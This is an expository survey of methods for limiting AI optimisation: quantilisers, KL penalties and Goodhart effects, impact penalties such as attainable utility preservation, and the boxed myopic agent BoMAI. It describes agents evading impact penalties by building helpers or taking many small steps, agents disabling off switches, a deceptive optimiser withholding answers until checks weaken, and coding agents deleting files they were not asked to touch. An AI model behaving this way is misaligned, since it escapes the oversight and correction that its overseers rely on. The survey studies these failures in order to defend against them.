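The top 10% of the base distribution consists of the crash plan, all of the company research and 2 percentage points of the index-fund plan. Dividing these shares by 0.1 gives the quantiliser's probabilities. The quantiliser nearly always does something a sensible trader would do, whereas a maximiser always crashes the market.

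With q = 1, a quantiliser imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions in the base distribution.

### The bound and its proof

In the table, the crash plan became ten times likelier, and no plan can do worse than that. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes D(a) for the base probability of an action a and Q(a) for the quantiliser's probability, and proves that

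Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Actions above the threshold for the top fraction have their probability divided by q, actions on the threshold get less than that, and the rest get zero.

Now let C(a) be any cost that is never negative. It can be something that the designers never thought of measuring. The quantiliser's expected cost is

Σ Q(a) C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) C(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) C(a),

which is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. If people cause some disaster once in a million tries, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000.

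The proof doesn't depend on the proxy, so the bound holds even if the proxy is useless or an enemy designed it. But the cost must be non-negative. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do hidden harm of 10 and the other half do hidden good of 10. The average harm is zero, so the bound of 1/q times the average is also zero, but a proxy that favoured the harmful half would give an average harm of 10.

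Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better trade-off between the proxy score and this kind of guarantee. *Another view of quantilizers* imagines that the proxy is accurate on average over the base distribution, but that an adversary decides where its errors fall. If there are 1,000 equally likely actions with an average hidden harm of 1, the adversary can put all 1,000 units of harm on the action a maximiser would pick. A 0.1-quantiliser chooses at random from 100 actions, so its expected harm is at most 10.

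Rewarding the maximiser partly for imitating people doesn't solve this. *When to use quantilization* points out that a system maximising a weighted sum of the proxy and similarity to human behaviour still tends to choose a single action, and the adversary can assign all of the harm to that action.

### When to imitate and when to maximise

A quantiliser is not always the best choice. Carey compares the three strategies by the true value they can guarantee, assuming people's own actions cause an average hidden harm of at most k.

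If hidden costs can be enormous but hidden benefits can't, quantilising has the best guarantee. With no hidden benefits at all, the guarantee is the average proxy score of the top fraction minus k/q. Suppose the proxy scores of people's actions are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 8, and k is 1:

| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
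| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (imitation) | 10.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 16.4 | 2 | 14.4 |
| 0.25 | 20.2 | 4 | 16.2 |
| 0.1 | 24.0 | 10 | 14.0 |
| 0.01 | 31.3 | 100 | −68.7 |

The guarantee is best at a moderate value of q, because as q shrinks, the score rises slowly while the possible harm rises in proportion to 1/q. If people's actions all had similar scores, imitating people (q = 1) would be best.

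The result changes if hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't. A few hugely beneficial actions could then make people's behaviour look fine on average, even though every action the quantiliser prefers does the maximum harm. A maximiser would do the same harm and score higher, so the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating. If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

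Carey tested all three strategies on three simple games with deliberately bad proxies. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot is supposed to travel as far as possible without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so systems trained to maximise it leaned over and fell. The quantilisers learned from 3,835 human attempts and did better than the maximiser, as quantilisers did in the other two games. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation in Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving game and in video pinball, the only one of the three games in which the theory gave them a guarantee. The quantilisers had to learn from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the strategy that the theorem describes.

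*When to use quantilization* suggests that quantilising suits a real task only if several conditions hold. Doing moderately better than a person must be good enough. Everything important must appear either in the proxy or in what people do. The system must not make rare, enormous benefits less frequent, and the proxy must rise steeply enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile. A confined design task like the bridge could plausibly meet these conditions. A general agent acting freely in the world probably couldn't, because its actions could cause very large benefits or harms.

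### Limits of the guarantee

The bound compares a quantiliser with its base distribution, so the bound is useless if that distribution is unsafe. Nobody knows how to write down a safe distribution for an open-ended task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a language model on human writing and prompting it to describe how a good and capable person would do the task. The model might describe the plan of someone who wrongly believes they are good, or write as a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. Strict selection by the quantiliser makes such unlikely outputs more likely.

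A learned imitation can also be more likely to cause a disaster than real people are. If people cause it once in a million tries but the imitation causes it once in a thousand, a 0.01-quantiliser could cause it once in ten.

Repeated choices weaken the bound much faster. If a quantiliser makes n independent choices, the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of up to (1/q)ⁿ. Suppose a disaster needs six steps, each with a base probability of 1 in 20. People would take all six by chance once in 64 million tries. A 0.1-quantiliser could raise the probability of each step to 1 in 2, so all six would happen once in 64 tries, even though each step would still look fairly ordinary.

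Designers can avoid this by quantilising over complete plans, so that the factor 1/q applies only once. The system then has to generate and rank whole plans in advance, which is hard when it needs to react to events. Risk also adds up across copies of the system. If each of 1,000 copies has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does can be as high as about 10%.

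The best actions may also be too rare for a quantiliser to draw. Mathematicians worked for years on the problem of touching spheres without finding AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593, so a base distribution of their usual attempts would almost never produce it. If such an idea turns up once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a billion to pick it reliably. That q amounts to 30 bits of selection, requires about a billion samples, and could make a disaster a billion times likelier. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that any quantiliser much more powerful than its underlying model is correspondingly more dangerous, and that developers would probably gain more from a bigger model.

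Taylor's design addresses an old worry about systems that aim for "good enough". Such a system might build a maximiser to do the job, since a maximiser would easily meet the standard. MIRI argues that a quantiliser will rarely do this if handing the task to a maximiser is rare in the base distribution. That assumption was reasonable in 2015, but a base distribution taken from people today would include many who hand difficult tasks to an AI agent.

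There is also no established way to train a quantiliser. A proponent of risk-averse AI, a related idea, calls this an open problem in Forethought's newsletter.

### Best-of-n and KL penalties

Developers of language models already use something close to a quantiliser. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n samples, so its probability is at most n times what it was under the original model. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a 0.01-quantiliser that uses the original model as its base distribution.

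Training a model by reinforcement learning has no such limit built in. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model P and a reference model R, it is

KL(P, R) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / R(a)).

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made an output, averaged over the trained model's outputs. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

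A quantiliser with q = 0.01 multiplies the probability of every output it can choose by 100, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the conventional formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 nats for n = 100.

A KL penalty limits only an average, so the three methods are less interchangeable than they look from these numbers. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model. A trained model could produce it 1% of the time and otherwise behave exactly as before. The harmful output would then be ten million times more likely, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.15 nats. A quantiliser with the same divergence couldn't make any output more than 1.2 times more likely.

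### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether training would exploit this gap depends on how much reward the rare output brings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reward has a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It can do this by obtaining a very large reward t with probability c/t, which raises the average by about c.

To raise the average by 10, for instance, a model could get a reward of at least 1,000 in 1% of cases. In the table below, the chance of a reward above t under the reference model is 1/t² for the heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ for the light one:

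| Reward t | How often the model must get it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 10.0 |

If the reward distribution has a light tail, large rewards are so improbable that seeking them out always takes about 10 nats of KL divergence. With a heavy tail, the divergence needed falls to zero, so no KL penalty of this kind would prevent the model from seeking them out. If the large rewards are errors in the proxy, the model is no more useful than before.

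A stricter cut-off doesn't restore the benefits either. The same paper analyses choosing at random among actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects almost entirely for error. The average true value then falls back to that of the base distribution, so quantilising gains nothing, although the bound on hidden costs still applies. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the gap between proxy and goal.

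If errors are light-tailed and independent, relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open-source reward models to find out which case applies in practice. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. The paper also searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have diverged by 13.35 nats and gained only 0.026 in average reward, so exploiting that text would not have been worthwhile.

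This is reassuring about those two models, but a light-tailed score doesn't prove that its errors are light-tailed. The errors are also probably not independent of true value. A reward measured in the outside world, such as money made by trading, could easily have a heavier tail than a network's rating of a paragraph.

### Measured curves and how to set the budget

The 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues also covered reinforcement learning. The true score, from the large reward model that stood in for people, again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, but reinforcement learning used up more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. The curve for reinforcement learning was

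true score = d × (α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty's strength). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. If α is 2 and β is 1, for example, the peak comes at d ≈ 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and training beyond it makes the answers worse.

The KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the true score. This suggests that stopping training at the same divergence would have worked just as well.

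*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, so overoptimisation occurs in these methods too.

Later work has tried to predict where the peak lies. Aouad and colleagues consider a proxy trained on M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain over the reference model is at most

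σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the ceiling. Allowing more divergence than the comparisons can support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with ln(pM).

Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. The team trained proxies on datasets in that range, again with a large reward model in place of people, and used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true score that each proxy reached followed √(ln M) closely, though a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well.

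This rule is useful for deciding how a budget should grow, but it doesn't set the budget itself because p is hard to measure for real prompts. It also concerns the average quality of answers, while the quantiliser's bound is meant to guard against rare catastrophes. The theory leaves these out by assuming that true values follow a normal distribution.

### Agents that aim for a target

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators are developing aspiration-based agents, which have no quantity to maximise. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target.

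Take a feed ranker that should average 20 clicks per user per day. If showing the newest posts first brings 12 clicks and ranking by predicted engagement brings 32, the ranker can use engagement ranking with probability

(20 − 12) / (32 − 12) = 0.4

and show the newest posts the rest of the time. An average of 50 clicks would be as much of a failure as too few, so influencing users to click more no longer pays. The ranker also has no reason to eliminate uncertainty, unlike the bridge program that maximised the probability of holding 40 tonnes.

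However, many plans have the same expected value, and some of them are harmful. The ranker could also reach 20 clicks by showing a few extremely provocative posts. The researchers want the agent to choose among these plans by explicit safety criteria rather than at random. Where people can state the criteria, that may work better than a quantiliser, but a quantiliser offers some protection against harms nobody has thought of.

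### Adequate answers from an untrusted optimiser

A quantiliser's choice has to be truly random. Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) describes a way to impose that randomness on an optimiser that may be pursuing its own objective. The user can't see how the optimiser works and receives only its output, such as a machine design.

The user first decides what counts as adequate, then adds a random condition unrelated to the task. This condition uses a hash function, which converts any text into a number that looks random. The user picks a hash function with m possible values at random from a suitable family, and accepts only outputs that hash to 0. Each possible output therefore has a 1 in m chance of meeting this condition.

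Suppose there are 10³⁰ adequate designs, of which 10¹⁰ are dangerous because they also serve the optimiser's own purposes. With m = 10²⁰,

- the chance that even one dangerous design is allowed is at most 10¹⁰ / 10²⁰, or one in ten billion;
- about 10³⁰ / 10²⁰ = 10¹⁰ adequate designs are still allowed.

However hard the optimiser searches, there is almost certainly no dangerous design left for it to find. To check its answer, the user only has to confirm that the design is adequate and hashes to 0. If m is close to the total number of adequate designs, only about one of them remains, and the method becomes a quantiliser whose base distribution gives every possible output equal probability.

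The user has to choose m without knowing either number in the example. If the optimiser returns nothing, the user may be tempted to try again with a smaller m, but a deceptive optimiser might withhold answers until the condition is weak enough to let a dangerous one through. Fischer suggests comparing the responses of several optimisers, and regards the whole method as a last resort.

A commenter objects that dangerous outputs may not be rare. An ordinary plan for curing cancer might store the optimiser's own files in a database with a default password, and outsiders could then copy them. Most plans leave some security hole unless somebody works hard to close it, so this could happen without malicious planning. Fischer replies that people can guard against such accidents by conventional means, such as keeping the optimiser off the internet, and that removing a superhuman adversary is still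 a large gain.

The reply is fair, but it depends on most of the adequate options being safe, as quantilisers also do. If 1% of them were dangerous, a requirement strict enough to leave only about ten designs would still have roughly a one in ten chance of leaving a dangerous one among them.

### The case for a general limit on optimisation

All these methods require designers to decide how much optimisation to allow. The case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes for limiting general-purpose AI runs as follows:

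1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because data are finite, the network can't represent every possible function, and training stops before it finds the best solution.
2. The objective is only a proxy anyway, since human preferences are too vague and inconsistent to write as a formula.
3. If the gap between proxy and goal has a heavy enough tail compared with the goal itself, strong optimisation makes the outcome worse.
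4. Nobody can measure that tail in advance for something as complicated as human preferences, so nobody can locate the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful.
5. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable general agent with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction.

The paper proposes either stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or limiting the model's size so that it can't be optimised any further.

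Few researchers would dispute the first two premises. The third rests on theorems about particular families of distributions, and the paper goes beyond them when it calls the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The limited measurements in *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggest lighter tails, at least for reward models of that period. The fourth premise is also a problem for the proposed remedy, since developers who can't locate the breaking point can't tell how large a safety margin they need. And a limit on training doesn't restrict how hard the finished system searches when people use it, whereas a quantiliser limits each decision.

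*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving a theorem. It studies agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, and gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Marklund and colleagues say that this applies to any objective that today's AI companies produce, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem because it requires the real world to meet the theorem's conditions.

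*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. This hypothesis may be very hard to test. The paper describes what a mathematical model would need before it could test the usual argument for it. Concepts such as "human" and "harm" would have to emerge from simpler parts instead of being built in, and the agent would have to be able to take apart almost anything in its environment. The model would also need a realistic way for an agent to escape its restrictions, such as copying itself or influencing other agents.

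The railway junction with two switches fails this test, because its designers labelled one setting a collision from the start. A model that passed might be too complicated for even an outstanding team of experts to solve. Kovarik and colleagues therefore take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and warn that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

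## Impact penalties: charging an optimiser for side effects

An impact penalty lowers an optimiser's score when the system changes the world more than its task requires. Unlike a quantiliser, which makes the search less selective, it leaves both the strength of the search and the original objective unchanged. The approach appeals to designers because it is fairly easy to say what a cleaning robot should do and very hard to list everything it should leave alone. The penalty for shifting users' tastes that Carroll and colleagues tested on recommenders was a special case.

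*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that a penalty must treat differently. One agent must cross a room quickly, and the shortest path goes through a vase. Another must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but rule out the omelette. A penalty can be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by going through the vase, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

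### Baseline, measure and weight

Most proposals fit a formula that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) use in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*:

score = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state).

Designers have to choose a baseline to compare the world with, a measure d of the difference, and a weight λ.

If an impact penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, it also penalises changes that would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three measures they tried, an agent penalised for departures from the starting state took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it. An *inaction* baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would look if the agent had never acted. A *stepwise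 inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step.

The simplest measure of difference from the baseline is whether the agent could still return to it. After the agent breaks one vase it can't, so breaking another 99 adds nothing to the penalty. Better measures are based on how much the agent has made unreachable.

If the weight is too small, the agent ignores the penalty. If it is too large, the agent does nothing at all.

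### Attainable utility preservation

The best-known measure is attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need not have anything to do with the task. For goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal, as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less. With n goals, and ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

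penalty(s, a) = (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent trains on its task reward minus λ times this penalty. The 2019 version adds up the changes and divides by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

The agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals, which are used only to measure what it could do. Spilt paint makes many goals for a factory harder to achieve, probably including whatever the designers wanted but forgot to specify. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals is therefore likely to stay able to pursue the right one once somebody corrects its objective.

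Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the off switch greatly increases what it can do. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that increase.

#### A box in a corner

In this small warehouse, a robot has to get from A1 to B3. It can push the box but can't pull it.

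| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | robot | | |
| 2 | | pillar | |
| 3 | box | target | |
| 4 | | | |

The short route takes three moves. The robot goes down to A2, then down to A3, which pushes the box into the corner at A4, and then right to B3. The long route, through column C, takes five moves. If the robot earns 10 for arriving and loses 1 per move, the short route is worth 7 and the long one 5.

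Take four auxiliary goals, one for having the box on each square of column A. To keep the sums simple, ignore discounting and count a goal as 1 if the robot could still achieve it and 0 if it couldn't. Before the push all four are possible, because the robot can push the box down from above, or walk round to A4 and push it up. Afterwards the box is stuck at A4. The penalty for the push is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75.

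Every other move on either route carries no penalty, since it leaves the same goals possible as standing still. With λ = 4, the short route is worth 7 − 3 = 4, so the robot walks round the box. With λ below about 2.7, it pushes the box. In full AUP, walking away from the box also carries a small penalty, because the robot would need longer to get back to it.

#### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world, compared with the baseline, and averages the losses. It heavily penalises pushing the box into the corner, because every state with the box elsewhere is then out of reach. AUP generalises relative reachability by replacing states with arbitrary goals. This is also more practical, because the exact version of relative reachability needs a figure for every pair of states,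 or 100 million figures for a world with only 10,000 states.

Turner and colleagues compared attainable utility preservation (AUP) with relative reachability in five tiny grid worlds. An AUP agent that could simulate nine steps ahead avoided the side effect in all five. The side effects included trapping a crate, bumping into a person and disabling an off switch. Relative reachability failed two tests, one with the off switch and one with a vase. It failed because of its baseline and because it penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well. In the crate test, five random goals were enough for AUP to work.

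### The SafeLife experiments

These grids each have a few dozen states and one possible accident. SafeLife is a much harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells come alive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Wainwright and Eckersley proposed it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) as a way to measure progress on side effects, which they called a large and unsolved problem.

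In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested an impact penalty in a grid world. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The grid also held fragile green patterns that the task reward did not count, and the agent could disrupt a moving one just by walking up to it. The side-effect score was the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have developed without the agent. A score of zero means no side effects, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4.

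A neural network generated the auxiliary goal automatically. While the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, the network learned to compress the agent's view of the grid into a single number, and a high value of that number became the goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal. It then learned the actual task with the penalty switched on, usually for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

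| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the comparison agent's | AUP's task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a cruder penalty, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent on the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

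AUP reduced side effects on every task without any information about green cells, which is impressive given that nobody designed its auxiliary goal. But the main tests used the same eight levels each agent had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, though AUP still did better than the comparison agent. The best settings are also poorly understood. One auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues, and an agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

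### Tests on language-model agents

Coding agents now cause side effects on real computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, 42% of which involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple file-management jobs. One agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, deleted files it hadn't been asked to delete in 24% of the jobs. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) identifies such effects partly by whether a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without them.

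Nobody can calculate how well a language model could pursue each of a set of auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace those values with ratings from other models. Each overseer rates every action open to the agent, and the penalty adds up how far its ratings differ from those it gives a cautious baseline action. The weight adjusts itself after each step:

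new λ = old λ + η × (violation − target rate).

With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a step with one avoidable violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in ten has such a violation.

They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical acts such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The results for one game were:

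| Setting | Violations | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% without reducing reward. In a second test, a coding agent had hidden instructions to misbehave, and weaker overseers also kept it close to its target rates.

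This solves the problem of choosing λ but loses part of AUP's appeal, because something has to recognise a violation after every step. The method therefore offers little protection against harms that nobody has thought of. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against very rare catastrophes.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises only listed bad actions that a simple program can detect, such as wiping a directory. A small model trained this way on command-line tasks committed 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 without the penalty. Success rates were about the same, and low, in both cases. Training with the penalty but no task reward reduced success to zero in every run, because the safest policy was to do nothing.

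### Undoing wanted effects

Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalised for it at every later step. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with several versions of this penalty rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt.

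The stepwise baseline fixes this case, because the agent is penalised for the rescue only once and gains nothing by reversing it. But it also removes the incentive to undo harmful effects. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts the door. Another fix keeps the inaction baseline and goes on rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem is unsolved.

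Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a driving agent stops steering on a winding road, the car crashes, so a penalty measured against that outcome wouldn't penalise the agent for spilling coffee on the seats. A backup controller like those in aircraft would be a better baseline, but somebody has to design one for each task.

### Building a helper

AUP measures only what the agent itself could do. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong shows how an agent could exploit this by building a helper robot. In his grid world, the single auxiliary goal is to reach a red button. The agent programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. During construction the agent could still reach the button as quickly as before, and the finished helper can't block it in time, so the penalty is zero. From then on the agent does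 nothing, which AUP never penalises, while the helper acts without any penalty.

Simulating further ahead restricts the helper a little, because the helper must leave the agent able to reach the button. Switching to the inaction baseline also restricts the helper, but not enough. In one version, a heavy penalty on gains in ability keeps the agent at least eight squares from the button, so it must take a 28-move detour to its real target. A helper can go straight there in nine moves, because the penalty depends on the agent's distance from the button, not the helper's.

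To fix this by counting the helper's abilities as well, the penalty would need a definition of a helper. Armstrong points out that the agent could get the same result by rolling a boulder, and a boulder has no abilities to count because it can't try to do anything.

Using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal is more promising, but the agent could still avoid the penalty. An agent would build a powerful helper to get more of its task done, so the penalty should reflect that gain. However, the agent could program the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and not at all if it finishes a turn late. The agent is then equally able to do its task whether it builds or pauses for a turn, so the penalty is again zero.

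*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) combines an AUP-based term with a separate requirement that any helper obey shutdown commands. That would let people stop a harmful helper once they noticed it, but applying the rule still requires a way to identify what counts as a helper.

Armstrong worked out these tricks by hand, so they don't show that a trained agent would find them. Stronger optimisers, for which the penalty matters most, are more likely to find them.

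### Many small steps

Under the stepwise baseline, each comparison starts from the world as the agent's last action left it, so it leaves out earlier changes. This needn't matter if the penalty for each change is proportional to its size. If the world changes only when the agent acts, the penalties for a series of small steps add up to at least the penalty for making the same overall change in one step.

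Designers create the loophole if they ignore small changes so that the agent can move freely. If changes below 0.05 carry no penalty, twenty steps of 0.04 add up to an unpenalised change of 0.8, which is more than the robot's penalty for trapping the box. Designers can remove the allowance and accept a more timid agent. They can also measure the total change against a world in which the agent never acted, but that gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt. Overman and Bayati's method has a built-in allowance, since a 10% target permits about 1,000 violations in 10,000 steps.

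Delayed effects cause a similar problem. In one of the 2019 grids, the agent had two steps in which to disable its off switch. Waiting at the first step still left time to disable it at the second, so the comparison between disabling and waiting showed little difference. With that experiment's discounting, the unscaled penalty for disabling the switch was 1, instead of the 250 that a comparison with being shut down would have given. Simulating several steps of inaction after each choice fixed this in the grid, but it requires a good model of the world and can't catch effects that arrive after the simulation ends.

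### When the task is a large effect

An impact penalty works against any task meant to cause large changes, such as eradicating a disease. Lowering the penalty weight λ allows the intended change, but also allows unwanted changes of the same size.

Even a modest task can go wrong if the penalty measures only the size of a change. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction produces 1 kg of poison and another produces 10 kg of oxygen, it chooses the first, whatever the value of λ. A penalty could also discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so for free.

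Better prediction can make an impact penalty less useful. In a chaotic system such as the weather, almost any action eventually changes the details of what happens. An agent that could foresee those details would expect a large penalty for almost every action and might do nothing, unless the impact measure distinguished trivial changes, such as a shifted cloud, from serious ones, such as a hurricane.

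Designers can fix this in AUP by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, so that poison incurs a larger penalty than oxygen. But they then have to write down much of what the penalty was supposed to let them leave out. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask a person before acting. That would let a large, useful change go ahead, provided the person has time to answer and can understand what the system is proposing.

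## Short horizons: removing the reward for long-term plans

An impact penalty penalises an agent for gaining influence. A short horizon instead removes the incentive to gain it, because influence takes effort now and the objective stops counting reward before the benefit arrives. An agent that spends a day breaking into the computer that records its score loses a day's work and gains nothing until the next day. If its objective counts only the first day's score, the break-in just lowers its reward. Similarly, changing a user's tastes lost clicks for any recommender that looked fewer than nine rounds ahead.

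A short horizon removes the agent's reason to break in, even if the agent is still able to, so designers could in principle use it on a system with very broad skills. It does nothing to prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, as happened with the chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users.

### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an agent that could take on any task and would still have no reason to seek power in the outside world. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, where "myopic" means that it considers only near-term reward. It works in episodes:

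1. A human operator enters a sealed room with the agent's computer in its wall, and the door locks.
2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps.
3. The operator can press a button to leave early. The episode then ends before the door opens, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
4. The next episode starts when an operator comes back.

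The agent picks its actions to maximise the total reward of the current episode. It could try to talk the operator into doing something outside the room, but every reward for that episode is final by the time the operator leaves, so even taking over the world would not increase its total.

In the paper's design, the room is a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum in each gap. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either gap rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's.

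#### The theorem

The argument so far has a gap, because the agent has to learn how its rewards arise and could get this wrong. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell, rather than the number the operator enters. The two have always matched, so past evidence can't show which belief is right. An agent with this mistaken belief might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell.

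Cohen and colleagues respond by making some beliefs less likely from the start. The agent plans with whichever model of the world it currently finds most probable. Before it sees any data, a model that needs ℓ cells of memory to simulate an episode gets a weight proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

With β = 0.1, a model that uses six more memory cells than another starts out a million times less probable. A model in which tampering outside the room affects the episode's reward should use more memory than one in which the outside world stands still during an episode, because it has to simulate the outside world as well as the room.

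The theorem calls a model benign if an episode's rewards don't depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode caused. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent plans only with benign models. The proof has three parts:

- With enough experience, the agent's leading model becomes accurate about what follows from its own behaviour.
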